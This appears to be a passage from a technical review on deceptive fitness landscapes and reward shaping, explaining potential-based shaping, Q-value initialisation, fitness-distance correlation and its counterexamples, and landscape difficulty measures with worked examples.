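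They also tried training the network to place candidates with similar fitness close together. This improved results on two tasks where a robot had to run as fast as possible. On one of them, combining it with the deletions gave a median 34% above that of MAP-Elites with hand-chosen dimensions. But training the network this way slowed the search in the first maze, probably because fitness there, as in Lehman and Stanley's maze, doesn't distinguish a dead end from the correct route.

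A poor description does not always trap the learner again. In the maze with the four-legged robot, MAP-Elites with dimensions picked at random from the robot's state was slower and varied widely between runs. But hand-chosen dimensions gave only a modest improvement, and learned dimensions did not reliably beat random ones.

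## Does a shaping reward that keeps the optimal policy also keep learning fast?

MAP-Elites protects unusual candidates from a misleading reward by giving them their own cells. Designers who want to guide a learner through the reward itself rely instead on a kind of extra reward that never changes which policy is best, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) identified in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Hlynsson and Wiskott used this kind of reward when they added a learned distance to their agent's reward.

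A deceptive reward already has the right best policy, so preserving that policy can't by itself prevent deception. Preventing it depends on how the extra reward affects a learner that is still far from the best policy. In simple tasks, that effect depends largely on whether the extra reward makes untried actions look better or worse than they are.

### Why the best policy stays the same

Careless reward shaping changes the task. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes a 1998 report by Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point and kept collecting the reward.

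Klassen reduces the problem to a few states in which the agent loses 1 point for each move and earns 100 for reaching the goal. If the designer adds 3 points for each move to the right, a step right and a step back earn 2 and −1. The agent then gains a point per round trip, so it can earn more by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. To fix this, the designer also subtracts 3 points for each move to the left. The two steps then earn 2 and −4, for a total of −2, the same as before any bonus was added.

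Ng and colleagues generalise the repair. The designer assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to every state $s$. A move from $s$ to $s'$ then earns the extra reward

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over an episode that runs through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, the discounted extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

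The potential of every state in between appears twice, with a plus sign when the agent enters the state and a minus sign when it leaves, so the two terms cancel. If the episode never ends and the potentials are bounded, $\gamma^T$ shrinks the last term to zero. If the episode ends, the designer has to set the potential of the final state to zero. Either way, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which the agent can't influence. Every policy's return from a given start therefore changes by the same amount, so the optimal policy stays optimal and a nearly optimal one stays nearly optimal.

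Ng and colleagues also show that any change not of this form, apart from rescaling the whole reward, may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends this result by identifying every change that preserves the optimal policies of a given task.

The proof implies that an evolutionary search that selects candidates by total return will rank them the same with this kind of shaping as without it. Correct shaping therefore couldn't have freed Conti and colleagues' humanoid from its enclosure or trapped one that was free. It can only affect learners that use the reward step by step.

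A time limit can easily break the guarantee that shaping keeps the optimal policy if the final potential isn't set to zero when the episode is cut off. With $\gamma = 1$ and a potential of minus the distance to the goal, the extra reward then adds up to how much closer to the goal the robot finishes than it started. This total ranks robots exactly as the fitness function did in Lehman and Stanley's maze, so it also rewards ending in a dead end near the goal.

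### What the agent earns on the way

Although the total is fixed, the reward for individual steps can differ greatly. For an agent 10 units from the goal, with $\gamma = 0.99$, the table shows the extra reward for one step under three potentials, where $d$ is the distance to the goal.

| Step | $\Phi = -d$ | $\Phi = -10d$ | $\Phi = 20 - d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit closer | 1.09 | 10.9 | 0.89 |
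| Standing still | 0.10 | 1.0 | −0.10 |
| One unit farther | −0.89 | −8.9 | −1.09 |

With $\Phi = -d$, the agent earns 0.1 per step for standing still, but this does not change the optimal policy. Standing still forever earns a discounted total of $0.1 / (1 - 0.99) = 10$, the same as walking straight to the goal. If the task also gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, walking there is better by the discounted value of that reward, about 0.91.

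A learner that hasn't worked out these totals can still get stuck. Suppose all its estimates start at zero and it happens to stand still first. It earns 0.1, so standing still now looks better than anything untried, and a greedy learner does it again. If each new estimate replaces the old one, the estimate for standing still passes 1.09 after a dozen steps. From then on, even if the learner randomly steps towards the goal, that step looks worse than standing still the first time it is tried.

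Multiplying the potential by ten makes learning harder without changing the best policy. The two totals are now 100 each, but the advantage of reaching the goal is still only 0.91, so a one per cent error in either estimate is enough to hide it.

Adding 20 to the potential has the opposite effect. The learner now loses 0.1 points by standing still, so it soon tries something new. But the potential at the goal must be zero, so the learner loses 19 points on the last step, and once next to the goal it will try nearly everything else before taking that step.

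### Shaping and starting values

Wiewiora (2003) explains these effects in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* by comparing two Q-learning agents. Q-learning keeps a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$ and corrects one entry after each step. One agent receives potential-based shaping. The other receives only the task's reward, but its initial estimate for every action in state $s$ is higher by $\Phi(s)$.

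After a move from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, Q-learning compares the old estimate with the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. The difference is the error, and the algorithm moves the estimate by a fixed fraction of it. For the agent with shaping, the error is

$$r + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(s, a).$$

For the other agent, it is

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} \left[\Phi(s') + Q(s', a')\right] - \left[\Phi(s) + Q(s, a)\right].$$

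The potential $\Phi(s')$ is the same for every next action, so it can be taken outside the maximum, and the two agents' errors are equal. If both agents have the same experiences, they make the same corrections, so their estimates always differ by $\Phi(s)$. This difference is the same for all actions in a state. Greedy, epsilon-greedy and softmax choices depend only on differences between the estimates for different actions, so the agents behave identically.

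When an agent stores its value estimates in a table, shaping rewards at every step therefore have no more influence than a different starting estimate for each state would. Wiewiora recommends setting the starting values directly, and adds that the result extends to related algorithms such as Sarsa.

He also warns, based on earlier work on tasks with a goal to reach, that an agent may need exponential time to find the goal if its starting values are too low, whereas polynomial time is enough if they are too high and actions have fixed results. A potential can raise or lower these values.

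### Undoing a misleading potential

A row of three cells shows both cases. The start is in the middle, with a dead end on the left and the goal on the right. The agent loses 1 point per move, and there is no discounting. The designer gives the dead end a potential of 10, the start 4 and the goal 0. By Wiewiora's result, these numbers are the agent's starting estimates. The agent always takes the action with the highest estimate and goes left if there is a tie. Each new estimate replaces the old one.

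| After | Left from the start | Back from the dead end | Right from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| Trip 1 to the dead end | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| Trip 2 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Trip 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Trip 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Reaching the goal | 3 | 3 | −1 |
| Trip 5, in the next episode | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Trip 6 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Trip 7 | −2 | −2 | −1 |
| Reaching the goal again | −2 | −2 | −1 |

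On its first trip, the agent trusts the high number at the dead end, which raises its estimate for going left to 9. Each round trip then loses 2 points and lowers the estimate by 2. After four trips, the agent tries going right and reaches the goal. It has now learned that going right is worth −1, but its estimate for going left is still higher, so it returns to the dead end three more times in the next episode. From the third episode on, it goes straight to the goal.

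The agent takes 16 steps over the first two episodes, compared with 6 if all estimates start at zero. Multiplying the potentials by ten raises the 16 to 106. A smaller learning rate delays the agent further, since each trip then removes less of the error. But the agent always escapes eventually, because every visit to the dead end lowers its estimate of the value of going there.

Now suppose that reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and other moves give 0, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and potentials of 0 at the dead end, −1 at the start and 0 at the goal. The agent goes left, and its estimate for that move becomes 0. Its estimate for coming back is also 0, while its estimate for going right stays at −1. These estimates don't change as the agent moves between the start and the dead end, so a greedy agent goes back and forth forever. Random actions would soon correct this here, because the goal is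 one step from the start. If reaching the goal required many correct random moves in a row, as in the combination lock, the chance of making them all would shrink exponentially with the number of moves.

The same potential can produce both outcomes on the board with the U-shaped wall. Let the potential be minus the straight-line distance to the goal. If every move gives a reward of −1, no state starts below its true value, because the straight-line distance is never greater than the number of moves. D3 starts at −3 although its true value is −11 without discounting, so the agent is drawn into the pocket but gets out again, as it does under the distance reward when every estimate starts at zero. If only the goal gives a reward, every true value is positive and every starting value short of the goal is negative. Pushing against the wall at D3 then earns 0.03 in shaping reward at $\gamma = 0.99$,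 and the estimates for staying in the pocket only rise, so a greedy agent that has settled there never leaves.

### What shaping does not change

Dann and colleagues reach a related conclusion using the myopic exploration gap, their measure of how easily random exploration reveals a better policy. Potential-based shaping leaves this gap unchanged in tabular tasks, so by this measure it does not help an epsilon-greedy agent explore.

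They test this on an apparent counterexample. An agent descends a binary tree with $H$ levels by choosing left or right at each branch, and only one leaf is the goal. The shaped reward gives 1 point for a correct first choice and subtracts 1 point for the first wrong choice after that. An agent that maximized only its next reward would go straight to the goal, yet the gap is exponentially small in $H$.

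Learning speed depends on the agent's starting estimates. If they are all zero, the agent soon takes the correct first branch by chance and earns the point. Each later wrong turn loses a point, which is worse than the zero it expected, so it avoids that turn after trying it. It needs on the order of $H/\varepsilon$ episodes, or about 200 for a tree with $H = 20$ levels and $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

If the estimates all start at −1, the result of a wrong turn exactly matches the agent's estimate, so the agent learns nothing from its mistakes. It has to follow the whole path by luck, which takes at least $2^{H-2}$ episodes, or about 260,000.

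Zero is a high starting value under the shaped reward but a low one under the original reward, which the agent receives only at the goal. With the original reward, an agent whose values start at zero also needs exponential time. Dann and colleagues conclude that shaping speeds up learning here by changing how optimistic the starting values are, and that epsilon-greedy exploration does not contribute to the speedup.

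### Why shaping often works in practice

Even if shaping only changes starting values, it can help a great deal when those values are good. Ng and colleagues report substantial reductions in learning time. In one of their experiments, which Klassen describes, an agent crosses an open grid from corner to corner. It loses 1 point per step, and one time in five it moves in a random direction. Ng and colleagues estimated the value of a cell as minus the number of moves to the goal, divided by 0.8 to allow for failed moves. They tried both this estimate and half of it as the potential.

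There was no wall to make the estimate misleading. Every true value is negative, so initial values of zero would also have been optimistic, and the agent could have learned without help. With a potential close to the true values, the agent doesn't have to learn how far away the goal is.

In another version, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The potential was based on a rough estimate of the time left, which treated the five stages of the journey as equally long. An agent with two flags was estimated to be halfway through the third stage, with half the total time left. Though rough, this estimate gives the agent a reason to prefer states with more flags.

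The ideal potential is the true value of each state under the best policy. With this potential, the total reward from the task and the shaping averages zero for the best action in every state and less for every other action, so the agent no longer needs to look ahead. But the designer would have to solve the task to write down that potential, just as they would to supply exact distances.

Neural networks complicate the comparison with starting values. Wiewiora suggests that shaping may still have an advantage for agents that can't store a separate value for every state, because the designer can choose any potential function, even one the agent's own estimates couldn't represent. A network also tends to lose its starting values as it learns, while shaping rewards continue to arrive.

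The gain can be small, however. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares potential-based shaping with ordinary extra rewards on a humanoid robot and finds only marginal benefits in learning speed. The clearer advantage was that the potential-based terms were easier to tune, because changing their size did less harm.

### Small differences between actions

A learner may also be slow because the right action is only slightly better than the alternatives. The difference in value between the best and second-best actions is called the action gap. Potential-based shaping can't enlarge this gap because it shifts the values of all actions in a state by the same amount.

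*Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* shows that rewards with the same optimal policy can differ greatly in how fast an agent learns from them. Sowerby, Zhou and Littman generated about 10 million random reward functions for a small grid with a goal and a lava pit, of which about 5,000 made the intended policy optimal. They ran Q-learning for 10,000 steps on each of those 5,000 and measured learning speed by how often the agent preferred the right action.

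One experiment used a row of 60 states with the goal at one end and $\gamma = 0.95$. A reward of 1 at the goal gives a smallest action gap of 0.0024, while a penalty of 1 for every step gives 0.0485. The agent learned much faster with the penalty.

Multiplying the goal reward by 20 and adding a constant potential of 20 gives the step penalty, because every step before the last then earns $0.95 \times 20 - 20 = -1$. The multiplication accounts for the whole increase in the action gap, but it doesn't change the behavior of a Q-learning agent that starts from zeros and chooses greedily or epsilon-greedily. The faster learning must therefore come from the potential rather than the larger gap. The potential makes every untried action look at least as good as it could be. Sowerby and colleagues also say that the penalty helps because the agent avoids actions it has already taken.

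Their dense rewards are better evidence that action gaps matter. One of these rewards gave every state its own value and had an action gap close to zero. It made the intended policy optimal, but the agent learned much more slowly from it than from a well-designed dense reward. But this is only one reward, chosen for its small gap, and it may also differ from the others in optimism.

Rewarding subgoals could also slow the agent down. With a step penalty of 1, Sowerby and colleagues marked every third state as a subgoal and reduced the penalty there to 0.7. The agent learned more slowly than it did with no subgoals. Subgoal rewards that rose towards the goal made it learn faster. They attribute the difference to how far ahead the agent has to look. With equal subgoal rewards, the right policy stays optimal only if the agent's discount factor is at least as high as the task's, about 0.95 per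 step. With rising subgoal rewards, 0.82 is enough, and with their best dense reward, 0.21 is enough.

### Waiting just short of the goal

Robot learning has given the formula new uses, because models that estimate progress supply a ready-made potential. The obvious reward is the change in estimated progress, $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. It looks like potential-based shaping, but the discount factor is missing. *Robo-Dopamine* works out what an agent that maximises its discounted return would then earn in an endless episode:

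$$-\Phi(s_0) + (1 - \gamma) \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1}\,\Phi(s_t).$$

The terms in the sum no longer cancel, so the agent earns more the longer it stays in a state that looks advanced. This gives it a reason to reach such a state and remain there.

The formula alone doesn't make waiting better than finishing, since a finished task has the highest progress. But waiting can be better when trying to finish is risky. Suppose a robot holds a peg over a hole at progress 0.9. An attempt to insert the peg succeeds one time in five and raises progress to 1. Otherwise the robot drops the peg out of reach, and progress falls to 0.2 and stays there. On average an attempt changes progress by $0.2 \times 0.1 - 0.8 \times 0.7 = -0.54$. Even if the task gives another point for success, an attempt is worth −0.34 and waiting is worth 0, so the robot waits forever.

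With the discount factor included and $\gamma = 0.99$, the robot loses 0.009 for each step it waits at a potential of 0.9. If it waits forever, its discounted losses add up to 0.9, the same amount it would lose by dropping the peg or inserting it. The shaping therefore doesn't affect the choice between waiting and trying, and the one-in-five chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile.

Huajie Tan and colleagues, who built the system, tested the difference on three real tasks. The full method succeeded 85.0% of the time. Without the correct form of shaping, success fell to 41.3%, and the robot tended to stop once it reached a state that was good enough. This is unusually direct evidence that preserving the optimal policy can matter in practice.

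It's less clear how much the shaping adds to a reward for success alone. On ten simulated tasks, the final success rate was 81.0% with shaping and 79.9% without. Shaping mainly made learning faster, cutting the attempts needed to reach 80% of the final rate from 560 to 395. On eight real tasks, the method reached 95.2% against 68.0% for the comparison, which also used a different learning algorithm.

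The guarantee also applies only to the policy that is optimal for the success reward, and that reward can be wrong. The system awards the point for success whenever estimated progress reaches 0.95, so if the model overestimates progress on an unfinished task by enough, the robot earns the point without finishing.

For this reason the system can discount advice that looks unreliable. It estimates progress twice, once by comparing the current view with the start and once by comparing it with the goal. On familiar views the two estimates tend to agree, and on strange ones they tend to diverge. The system gives each new estimate the weight

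$$w = \exp\left(-\alpha\,\frac{(\Phi_B - \Phi_F)^2}{\bar\Phi^2}\right),$$

where $\Phi_F$ and $\Phi_B$ are the two estimates, $\bar\Phi$ is their average and $\alpha$ sets how strict the check is. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to avoid division by zero.) Estimates of 0.5 and 0.5 get full weight. With $\alpha = 1$, estimates of 0.2 and 0.6 get a weight of 0.37, so the recorded progress moves much less. A low weight leaves the robot without guidance in unfamiliar places instead of with false guidance. But two estimates from the same model can agree and both be wrong, and then the check does nothing.

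### Potentials from the agent's own estimates

An agent can also build the potential from what it has learned so far. *SLOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that plan with a learned model of the world. Such an agent simulates many sequences of actions, keeps those with the highest predicted return and searches near them for better ones. If the only reward is at a goal beyond its planning horizon, the predicted returns are all close to zero, so the agent keeps a random selection of sequences and its search makes no progress toward the goal.

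SLOPE uses the agent's current value estimates, multiplied by a scale $\eta$, as the potential. The agent learns to predict the shaped reward, so its prediction for each imagined step reflects whether that step leads to states it already values more. To keep the potential steady, SLOPE takes the estimates from a slowly updated copy of the value network. The potential still changes during training, and Li and colleagues claim that the optimal policy stays the same only for each fixed version of it. They also state that keeping the same optimal policy doesn't by itself guarantee faster learning.

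Ordinary value estimates are averages, so a few successes among many failures barely raise them. SLOPE deliberately makes its estimates optimistic by giving more weight to errors on the low side. If $\tau$ is the weight for estimates that are too low and $1 - \tau$ the weight for those that are too high, a state from which a fraction $p$ of attempts earn 1 and the rest earn 0 gets the value

$$\frac{\tau p}{\tau p + (1 - \tau)(1 - p)}.$$

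If one attempt in ten succeeds, $\tau = 0.5$ gives the plain average of 0.10. The best setting in the experiments, $\tau = 0.55$, gives 0.12, and $\tau = 0.9$ would give 0.50. Li and colleagues found that very high settings reduced performance because they made the potential unreliable.

They tested SLOPE on more than 30 tasks, including 20 simulated ones from four benchmarks with sparse rewards. With rewards only for success, the planning agent it builds on failed on all 20, while SLOPE outperformed the other methods on all four benchmarks. On a real robot arm, after about an hour of training, SLOPE pushed a cube to its target in 65% of trials and grasped one in 65%. MoDem, an earlier method that also learns from demonstrations, succeeded in 15% and 35%, respectively. Removing the potential and the optimism caused a severe drop in success, much larger than the drop from removing SLOPE's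 other additions.

This kind of guidance had its largest advantage over exploration bonuses on a task that required precise movement. Li and colleagues gave three bonus methods the same demonstrations and planner as SLOPE. On a pick-and-place task, two of the bonuses helped considerably but took longer than SLOPE. On a peg-insertion task, all three did worse than having no bonus, while SLOPE succeeded about 90% of the time. Few movements insert a peg, and Li and colleagues suggest that the bonuses drew the agent away from the narrow region shown in the demonstrations.

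The demonstrations matter to this result because a potential made from the agent's own values is flat until the agent has seen some success. SLOPE therefore spreads information about a route that someone has already found. Any errors in the values carry over into the reward. Performance was best when the potential's scale was $\eta = 1$ and got worse at higher settings, even though, for a fixed potential, every setting has the same optimal policy.

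## Can deception be measured before a search is run?

Remedies for deception can hurt performance. On open ground, Conti and colleagues' humanoid did worse when novelty received half the weight. A designer who knew that a reward had no traps could skip such remedies, and one who had found a trap could repair the reward, for instance by sending the agent to B1 first. Without a test, designers who use diversity and directed exploration don't know how large a risk they are guarding against.

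Researchers in evolutionary computation have looked for a test for deception since the 1980s. The best-known test compares each candidate's score with its distance from the goal.

### Fitness-distance correlation

Jones's thesis, *Evolutionary Algorithms, Fitness Landscapes and Search* (1995), treats a fitness function as an estimate of how far a candidate is from the goal. The better the estimate, the easier the search should be. Jones and Forrest (1995), in *Fitness Distance Correlation as a Measure of Problem Difficulty for Genetic Algorithms*, put a number on this. Take $N$ candidates with scores $f_i$ and distances $d_i$ from the nearest global optimum. The fitness-distance correlation is

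$$r = \frac{1}{s_F\, s_D} \cdot \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (f_i - \bar f)(d_i - \bar d),$$

where $\bar f$ and $\bar d$ are the means and $s_F$ and $s_D$ the standard deviations. For bit strings, the distance is usually the number of bits that differ from the goal.

The correlation lies between −1 and 1. When higher scores are better, a value of −0.15 or below predicts an easy problem, and 0.15 or above predicts a misleading one. Between those values, the correlation alone isn't enough to classify the problem, and Jones recommends plotting score against distance.

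If the score is the number of ones and the goal is all ones, each step away from the goal lowers the score by one, so $r = -1$. For the five-bit trap, the 32 strings have a mean score of 1.69 and a mean distance of 2.5. The covariance is 0.78, and the standard deviations are 1.18 for the score and 1.12 for the distance, which gives $r = 0.59$. The same calculation for shorter traps gives the following values.

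| Score | $r$ | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Number of ones, any length | −1 | easy |
| Two-bit trap | −0.43 | easy |
| Three-bit trap | 0 | unclear |
| Four-bit trap | 0.34 | misleading |
| Five-bit trap | 0.59 | misleading |

These predictions match the schema averages, by which deception also begins at four bits.

The correlation does not predict how long a search will take. A set of 20 five-bit traps side by side has the same correlation as a single trap, $r = 0.59$, because the covariance and both variances grow in proportion to the number of traps. Yet random drawing easily solves one trap, while mutation may need billions of tries to solve all 20.

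Jones and Forrest tested the measure on problems from the literature whose best solutions were known. They report that it classified easy deceptive problems as easy and difficult non-deceptive ones as difficult, so it predicted difficulty better than the schema definition does on those problems. Jones found this surprising because the formula doesn't take into account how a genetic algorithm works.

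### Distance in a maze

In Lehman and Stanley's maze, a robot's fitness is 300 minus its straight-line distance from the goal. The correlation between fitness and that distance is therefore exactly −1, wherever the walls are. By this test, the hard map should be as easy as maximizing the number of ones in a bit string, but fitness-based search almost always failed on it.

One correction is to measure distance along paths the robot can walk. On the board with the U-shaped wall, the correlation between the reward and the number of moves to the goal is −0.87 over all 28 open cells. That still predicts an easy problem, because in most cells a shorter straight line also means fewer moves. Over just the four cells from the start to the end of the pocket, which a greedy learner visits first, the correlation is +0.63. A correlation over the whole board can therefore fail to reveal a small trap that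 lies directly in the learner's path.

Other mazes do change the result for the whole map. In one such maze, two ten-cell corridors run side by side, separated by a thin wall and joined only at the far end. The start and the goal face each other across the wall at the near end, one cell apart in a straight line but 19 moves apart. The correlation with straight-line distance is still −1, but the correlation with walking distance is −0.05 over the whole map and close to +1 within the start's corridor.

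Lehman and Stanley's experiment searches by mutating neural networks, so the relevant distance is the number of mutations that separate a network from one that solves the maze. Even walking distance is an imperfect measure of this, because a small mutation can move a robot's final position a long way or not at all. Nobody can count the mutations without first finding the networks that solve the maze.

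### Two counterexamples

Altenberg (1997), in *Fitness Distance Correlation Analysis*, constructed a problem on which a genetic algorithm does well although the usual correlation is practically zero. The score depends on how often a string switches between 0 and 1. If $k$ is the number of switches and $d$ the number of zeros in a string of length $n$, it is

$$\max\left[0,\; 1 - \frac{k}{2d(n-d)/n}\right].$$

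The denominator is the average number of switches in a random string with that many zeros. The string of all ones is the goal and scores 1. Altenberg slightly lowers the score of the string of all zeros so that only one string is best.

Flipping every bit leaves the number of switches unchanged, so apart from that small adjustment each string has the same score as its complement. If one is $d$ bits from the goal, the other is $n - d$ bits away. The contributions of each pair to the correlation cancel out, so the correlation is zero. The plot of score against distance shows no useful pattern either.

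Crossover solves the problem by joining stretches of identical bits. If 00001111 and 11110000 are cut in the middle and swap halves, one child is 11111111. In 200 runs without mutation, a genetic algorithm found the goal every time on 24-bit strings. On 50-bit strings it succeeded in 41% of runs, and the successful runs sampled about one in a billion of the possible strings. The problem is easy only in comparison with random search, which is the standard Altenberg uses.

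When mutation was the only operator, the algorithm found strings such as 00001111 but never the goal. With 64 bits, a string of 32 zeros followed by 32 ones scores 0.97, while a string one bit away from the goal scores at most 0.49. The problem is therefore a trap for mutation but not for crossover. When Altenberg measured distance by the number of crossovers needed to reach the goal, the correlation became clearly negative. Distances based on mutation showed the valley around the goal. These results support Jones's suggestion that distance should be based on the operator the search uses.

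Quick, Rayward-Smith and Smith (1998), in *Fitness distance correlation and Ridge functions*, attacked the more confident prediction, that a large positive correlation means a misleading problem. Jansen (1999), in *On Classifications of Fitness Functions*, writes out one of their functions. If a string of length $n$ has $u$ ones, then

$$\text{Ridge} = \begin{cases} n + 1 + u & \text{if all the ones come first} \\ n - u & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

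Almost everywhere, removing ones raises the score, so the score leads a hill climber away from the goal of all ones. But once the climber reaches all zeros, or meets the ridge on the way, it can add ones from the left and gain a point with each. It reaches the goal in at most on the order of $n^2$ steps.

With 20 bits, Ridge has a correlation of 0.999. A 20-bit trap has nearly the same correlation, but the (1+1) EA would need about $20^{20}$ tries to solve it. The 21 strings on the ridge, out of about a million, make the difference between an easy problem and a practically impossible one. A random sample of 1,000 strings would miss all 21 of them 98% of the time. Plots don't help much either, since Quick and colleagues found that many functions have the same plot as a Ridge function and that most of those functions are hard.

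### Ruggedness and neutrality

Other measures describe the shape of the score without using the position of the goal. A landscape is rugged if neighbouring candidates have very different scores. To measure this, researchers take a random walk, changing the candidate slightly at each step, and calculate the correlation $\rho(1)$ between each score and the next. Malan and Engelbrecht (2013), in *A survey of techniques for characterising fitness landscapes*, also give the correlation length,

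$$\tau = -\frac{1}{\ln \rho(1)},$$

which is roughly the number of steps after which scores become unrelated. Smaller values mean a more rugged landscape.

Neutrality is the extent to which changes leave the score unchanged. *Diagnosing Optimizer-Landscape Interaction via Representation in Subset Selection Multitasking* (2026) measures it as the share of steps on which the score changes by no more than a small tolerance. This share is high on a plateau, where the score doesn't guide the search.

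Neither measure detects the simplest kind of deception, a smooth slope that leads away from the goal, because both give the same values for a smooth slope that leads towards it. In a 20-bit trap, nearly every step of a random walk changes the score by one point, as it does when the score is the number of ones. Both functions have $\rho(1) = 0.90$, a correlation length of 9.5 and no neutrality.

These measures can still warn of other difficulties, provided the designer uses them together. In *Characterising Fitness Landscapes Through Evolvability*, Smith, Husbands and O'Shea cite work by Barnett on artificial landscapes in which the amount of neutrality changed how populations moved but not the correlation between neighbours. Neutrality is not always harmful. Malan and Engelbrecht describe a study by Beaudoin and colleagues in which adding neutrality made a deceptive landscape easier and an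 easy one harder. That study judged difficulty by fitness-distance correlation, so its results are subject to that measure's weaknesses.

Another idea is to measure how strongly the effect of one bit depends on the others. Jansen shows that one such measure, epistasis variance, is exactly the same for a very hard function and a trivial one. In the hard function, two opposite strings score 1 and all others score 0. The trivial function swaps these scores, so almost any first guess is a solution.

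### The goal has to be known already

Computing fitness-distance correlation also requires knowing the goal, which is what the search is supposed to find. Even if the goal is known, an exact value for binary strings of length $n$ requires scoring all $2^n$ of them, so in practice researchers estimate it from a sample.

*A Flexible and Generic Approach for Explainable Landscape Analysis* (2026) presents a software toolbox that replaces the unknown optimum with the best candidate in the sample. On a trap, this can reverse the sign of the correlation between score and distance. If a sample of the five-bit trap contains every string except 11111, the best candidate is the decoy, 00000. The score falls by one point with each bit of distance from 00000, so the correlation is −1 instead of +0.59, and the trap looks as easy as counting ones.

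The toolbox's own test on a small neural network is open to the same problem. The network had to learn XOR, a function that is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Error and distance from the best solution were almost perfectly correlated along the path taken by gradient descent, the usual method of training networks. For randomly chosen weights, the correlation was 0.09. The paper takes the near-perfect correlation as a sign that training did not get stuck, but a path into a dead end can produce the same pattern. On the board, each step from A3 to D3 raises the agent's reward by one point and reduces its distance from D3 by one, so reward and distance are perfectly correlated.

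Random samples may also contain almost nothing from the region that matters. Smith and colleagues report that in a robot control problem, fewer than 0.0001% of random candidates scored above half the maximum, although an ordinary search reached that level fairly easily. A sample that included candidates near the optimum would avoid this weakness, but collecting it would amount to solving the problem.

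Dann and colleagues' myopic exploration gap takes the learner into account, but it too requires a comparison with better policies, which the designer may not know. Malan and Engelbrecht cite a proof by He and colleagues that no general measure of difficulty can run in polynomial time unless fast algorithms exist for a large class of problems. Most computer scientists believe those problems have no fast algorithms.

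A designer who has a solution to a similar task can also follow it and see where the reward drops. On the board, the reward along a known route drops at B2 and B1. This checks only one route, and a learner might still reach the goal by another on which the reward never falls.

### Is deception what makes problems hard?

Even a perfect test for deception would be of limited use if searches mostly failed for other reasons. In the early 1990s, researchers disagreed about how much deception contributes to search failure. According to Lehman and Stanley's summary, *Fundamental Principles of Deception in Genetic Search* (Whitley, 1990) concluded that only problems with some degree of deception are challenging, while other researchers thought the field overrated deception.

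Grefenstette (1992), in *Deception Considered Harmful*, was one of the critics. His objection was to the averages on which the definition depends. A schema's average over all possible strings matters only if the population resembles a uniform sample, and selection soon makes it unrepresentative. In the five-bit trap, `0****` has a higher average than `1****` over all strings. In a population made up equally of 00000 and 11111, they average 4 and 5, so the comparison now favours the goal. (Crossover between the two strings may still break up the solution.)

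In *What Makes a Problem Hard for a Genetic Algorithm?*, Stephanie Forrest and Melanie Mitchell examine a failure that deception could not easily explain. Reiko Tanese had found that a genetic algorithm did worse than simple hill climbing on certain functions. Each function is a sum of terms, and each term adds or subtracts an amount depending on whether the number of ones in a fixed set of positions is even or odd. Flipping any one of those bits reverses the term's sign, so the term averages zero over any schema that leaves one of those positions open.

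Short patterns therefore carry no information about the solution, so crossover has no useful pieces to combine. Forrest and Mitchell prove that in every competition between schemata, at least one of the winners contains the best string, so these functions can't be fully deceptive. They attribute the difficulty mainly to overlap. Many terms share positions, so a change that improves one can worsen others. On an easier version with longer strings and less overlap, hill climbing succeeded in all 20 runs and the genetic algorithm in 17.

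They also note that a genetic algorithm can easily solve an only slightly deceptive problem, and that the Royal Road functions, which Mitchell, Forrest and John Holland designed without deception, can be made quite difficult. In *Pareto Optimality, GA-easiness and Deception*, Louis and Rawlins describe partly deceptive problems that are easy for genetic algorithms and hard for hill climbers, and they report preliminary experiments that support this.

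These examples count strongly against treating deception and difficulty as the same thing. How much of Whitley's claim they refute depends on how deception is defined. His weakest form requires only that the best short pattern disagree somewhere with the best longer pattern that includes its positions. It is unclear whether this definition applies when several patterns tie for best, as they do in Tanese's functions. Forrest and Mitchell show that under one natural extension of it, some functions of this type would contain deception.

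One proposal is to define a hard problem by how a given algorithm performs on it. Lehman and Stanley's working definition similarly calls a problem deceptive if a reasonable algorithm fails to solve it in a reasonable time. Such definitions avoid counterexamples, but only a search can show whether a problem meets them.

### Neural networks and control tasks

A further complication is that two learners can perform differently even if they change candidates in the same way. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) tests this on an artificial landscape with 128 parameters, only some of which affect the score. Along each parameter that affects the score, small ripples interrupt the path to a peak. The researchers ran a genetic algorithm and evolution strategies 24 times each, with random changes of the same size.

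With shallow ripples, evolution strategies ended in the right region in all 24 runs, even when all 128 parameters mattered. The genetic algorithm never did when 32 or more mattered, and a larger population helped little. An altered copy usually loses some score on every rippled parameter, and over many parameters these losses add up until even the best child scores below its parent. The genetic algorithm keeps only its best children, so it can't progress. Evolution strategies compare the altered copies with one another. All of them lose about the same amount to the ripples, so their ranking still reflects the underlying slope.

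Defining distance by the search operator made fitness-distance correlation work in Altenberg's example, but it would not help here, because both algorithms have the same score and alterations. They differ only in how they use the results.

The researchers suggest that this may explain why their genetic algorithm loses its advantage with larger networks, such as the one controlling HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. They tested the idea by mutating agents the algorithm had already trained. HalfCheetah was the only task where the mutated agents scored clearly worse than copies of their parents. This fits the explanation, but the researchers say they have not shown that HalfCheetah's landscape has the necessary structure.

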